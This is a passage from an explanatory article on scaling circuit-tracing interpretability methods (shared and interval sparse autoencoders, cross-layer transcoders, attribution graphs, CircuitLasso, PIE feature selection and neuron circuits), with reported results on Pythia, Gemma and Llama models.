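| Groups of similar layers | 6.01 | 5.94 | 6.43 |
| Groups of equal size | 5.40 | 6.01 | 6.63 |
| A smaller SAE for every layer | 7.37 | 7.10 | 8.10 |

Sharing a large dictionary worked better than giving each layer a small one. The rule for choosing groups mattered much less, and on the smallest model equal groups did better. Compared with full-sized SAEs at every layer, the shared SAEs raised the loss by about 0.6 percentage points more and left about 1.5 percentage points more of the activations' variance unexplained. Features from the two kinds of SAE were about equally easy for a language model to describe.

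Sharing dictionaries across layers also reduces the work of interpretation, because there are fewer features to label. Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and they replaced activations at one layer at a time. Their results don't show whether the slightly larger errors of shared dictionaries compound faster when several layers are replaced at once.

### Dictionaries at intervals

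Another way to save computation is to leave most layers without a dictionary. An 80-layer model would need 240 SAEs to cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. Later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, so a few SAEs there can capture the information at chosen depths.

Researchers tried this on Gemma 2 9B with four SAEs about ten layers apart. They learned a mask over the features, adjusting all its entries together to keep the model's answers while using as few features as possible. This preserved more of the behaviour with fewer features than choosing them by integrated gradients scores. One circuit kept 95% of the behaviour with fewer than 20 features. Using only four dictionaries also let the researchers leave out error terms.

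In one of their tasks, Gemma had to predict the output of short Python programs that look up a name in a dictionary (here, a Python table of names and values). The circuit suggested that Gemma checks whether the requested name has already occurred in the program and predicts an error message if it has not. The researchers used this to write a program in which the requested name occurred earlier but had no entry in the dictionary, and Gemma did not predict the error.

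Critics object that skipping layers can leave out the computation itself. In the extreme case, a single SAE at the last layer could preserve nearly all of a model's behaviour and reveal almost nothing about how the model produced it. The researchers accept that their circuits may miss how and when the model computes something. They reply that it is still useful to know which information reaches certain depths and how it changes between them, and the Python example supports this. But finding the layer where a harmful plan first forms might require the skipped layers.

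### Transcoders that write to later layers

Transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstruct an activation, are especially useful for tracing circuits. If attention patterns are held fixed, one transcoder feature's direct effect on another's input is linear, so a researcher can calculate it without running the MLPs in between.

Separate transcoders can still split one idea over several layers. If the MLPs at layers 4 to 7 all strengthen the same signal, four transcoders may learn four nearly identical features, and a circuit will include all of them. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used to study its models, lets one feature do the work of all four. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The approximation of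 the MLP output at layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ D(k→l)·z_k, summed over all layers k up to l,

where z_k contains the features that read from layer k, and the decoder D(k→l) converts them into a contribution to layer l. Training adds up the reconstruction errors at all layers, so it fits the layers jointly.

A model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoders of this kind. With 26 layers, a width of 2,304 and 16,384 features per layer (the dimensions of a small dictionary set for Gemma-2 2B), that makes 351 decoders with 13.2 billion parameters in total. One decoder per layer would need only 0.98 billion. Doubling the layers to 52 would raise these totals to 52 billion and 2 billion, respectively.

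McDougall and colleagues shortened this training by starting from dictionaries they had already trained separately. They go through the layers in order, take the most important features from each layer's dictionary, and mark similar features in later layers as duplicates to avoid choosing them again. The selection is sequential but needs no training between layers. Joint training then adjusts the combined dictionary. In a crosscoder built this way, the features stayed fairly close to their starting values, so separate training had already learned much of the joint dictionary.

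Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the cross-layer transcoder describes an 18-layer model by replacing all the model's MLPs with the transcoder's output. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. The match rate rose with the number of features, which reached 10 million, and was higher than with separate transcoders.

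Errors still compound because the joint objective covers only the decoders' combined output. During training, every encoder receives activations from the unmodified model. In the replacement model, the encoder at layer 10 receives a stream already altered by imperfect reconstructions at earlier layers. The first layer of this 18-layer model has no MLP, so the test replaced 17 MLPs. If each replacement had an independent 4% chance of spoiling the answer, half the answers would survive 17 replacements, but only about 8% would survive 62 replacements. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation suggests why small errors matter more in deep models.

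### Attribution graphs and what they omit

For circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues work with one prompt at a time and correct the replacement model so that it reproduces every logit of the original on that prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. At each layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's.

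They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

(activation of s) × (effect of one unit of s on the input to t).

The weights of the edges leading into a feature add up to its input. Researchers find all of a feature's incoming edges by working backwards from it, and they can trace many features in parallel because every calculation starts from the same stored run. About a hundred features are active per token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Removing the least influential nodes cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and lowers the share of explained behaviour by 20%.

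In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to features for their first letters, which led to the answer. "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph cannot show because the attention patterns are fixed.

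This omission can remove the central step of a mechanism, such as what the name-suppressing heads do in the Mary and John task. An attribution graph could show "Mary" moving to the final position and raising the correct logit, but not why the model attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

The error terms leave another gap because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error term stops there. A large error at layer 12 could contain the result of an important computation in layers 0 to 11, and the graph would not show where it came from.

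An exact match on one prompt also doesn't prove that the replacement model works the same way as the original, because the two might respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by strengthening or weakening features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects broadly matched the predictions, with some deviations. These checks are ordinary interventions, so each one requires recomputing the later layers.

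### Regression in place of interventions

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced in June, looks for connections in saved activations alone. It predicts each feature at a later layer from the features at an earlier one, using a regression that sets weak connections to zero:

minimise ‖Z_j − AᵀZ_i‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

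Z_i and Z_j hold the feature strengths at layers i and j over many prompts, and the nonzero entries of A become the edges of the circuit. The order of the layers determines the direction of each edge. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes. The regressions for different pairs of layers can then run in parallel. A 26-layer model has 325 pairs, or 25 if the researcher considers only consecutive layers. With 16,384 features per layer, each pair has 268 million possible edges.

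Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits, using the models' own components instead of SAE features. Its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, and about four fifths of these errors were missing edges. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was slightly more accurate, with an average difference of 2.98 edges, but it took 49.1 seconds per model, compared with 16.3 for CircuitLasso.

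Regression's speed advantage over integrated gradients may shrink in deeper models. In the paper's analysis, the regression's computation grows with the square of the number of places it connects, while the extra computation for integrated gradients grows only in proportion to depth. The minimum prompt length at which regression is guaranteed to be faster therefore rises roughly in proportion to depth.

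A regression also can't show whether one feature causes another. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso's edges showed a feature for "-self" persisting from layer 8 to layer 12, which is plausible. But CircuitLasso also linked the layer 12 feature to one for hunger and thirst at layer 11, probably because the two kinds of words often occurred in the same sentences. If changing the hunger feature has no effect on the "-self" feature, that edge reflects a correlation in the data rather than the network's computation. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against reading the edge weights as exact causal effects.

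The largest experiment with CircuitLasso removed gender-related features from a classifier of professions. On Gemma-2 9B, CircuitLasso selected the features in 107 seconds, while a method based on interventions took 908 seconds, and the resulting classifiers were about equally accurate. However, the experiment used features from a single layer, so it provides little evidence about tracing circuits through a deep model.

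### Choosing features before interpreting them

Once a dictionary is ready to use, its features still have to be interpreted. Language models can write the descriptions, but each feature adds to the work. In April 2026, Chen, He and Mesgarani proposed in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* to first choose the features that matter for a task, then interpret only those.

PIE estimates the importance of each cross-layer transcoder feature with a form of attribution patching. It multiplies the change in the feature between the clean and corrupted prompts by the directions the feature writes to, then by the gradients at the layers that receive them, and adds up the results.

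These scores ignore interactions, so a second version tests features that rank close to the cutoff. It pairs each one with eight features from the top of the ranking and measures

(effect of both together) − (effect of the first) − (effect of the second).

A positive result moves the feature up the ranking. The tests are independent and can be batched together. Limiting them to borderline features and a few partners avoids testing every pair.

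The table shows the KL divergence from the original model on the Mary and John task when only the selected features remain active. Lower is better.

| Selection method | Llama 3.2 1B, 50 features | Llama 3.2 1B, 200 features | Gemma-2 2B, 50 features | Gemma-2 2B, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activations | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Greedy patching | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
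| RelP | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Gradient scores | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Gradient scores with interaction tests | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The interaction tests helped with 50 features but made no difference with 200. Greedy patching, which resembles ACDC, hardly improved as the number of features rose. Chen, He and Mesgarani link this to the transcoders' robustness to changes in single features. Backup heads are similar in that they look unimportant when examined one at a time.

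They estimate that 50 features chosen with interaction tests preserve the model's behaviour about as well as 75 chosen without them, which leaves a third fewer features to interpret. But neither set preserves much of the behaviour. With 50 features, the circuits recovered only 30% of the logit difference in Llama and 34% in Gemma, and the results varied widely between prompts. Even with 200 features, they recovered only 43% in Llama and 55% in Gemma.

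### Neurons without dictionaries

The argument for dictionaries is that individual neurons often mix unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues agree, but they also found that a neuron's stronger activations are easier to interpret, and they note that attribution graphs made from neurons can still be useful.

Using neurons directly would avoid much of the work that grows with depth. Neurons need no further training and no decoders. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant), so no reconstruction error compounds from layer to layer. Neurons also did at least as well as SAE features in most of the MIB benchmark's comparisons.

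Neurons are less sparse than dictionary features, though. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and most of them activate at least slightly on every token, so a graph of neurons needs heavier pruning than one with a hundred active features per token. Li and Subramani found inconsistent neuron circuits, which suggests that a neuron with a clear meaning may play a part in a task on only some prompts.

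MLP neurons also cover only part of the network, so researchers still need other tools for the residual stream and the attention heads' choice of tokens. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects the residual stream and attention each to need its own method, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Even with readable neurons, measuring the full effect of changing one would still require running the later layers again.
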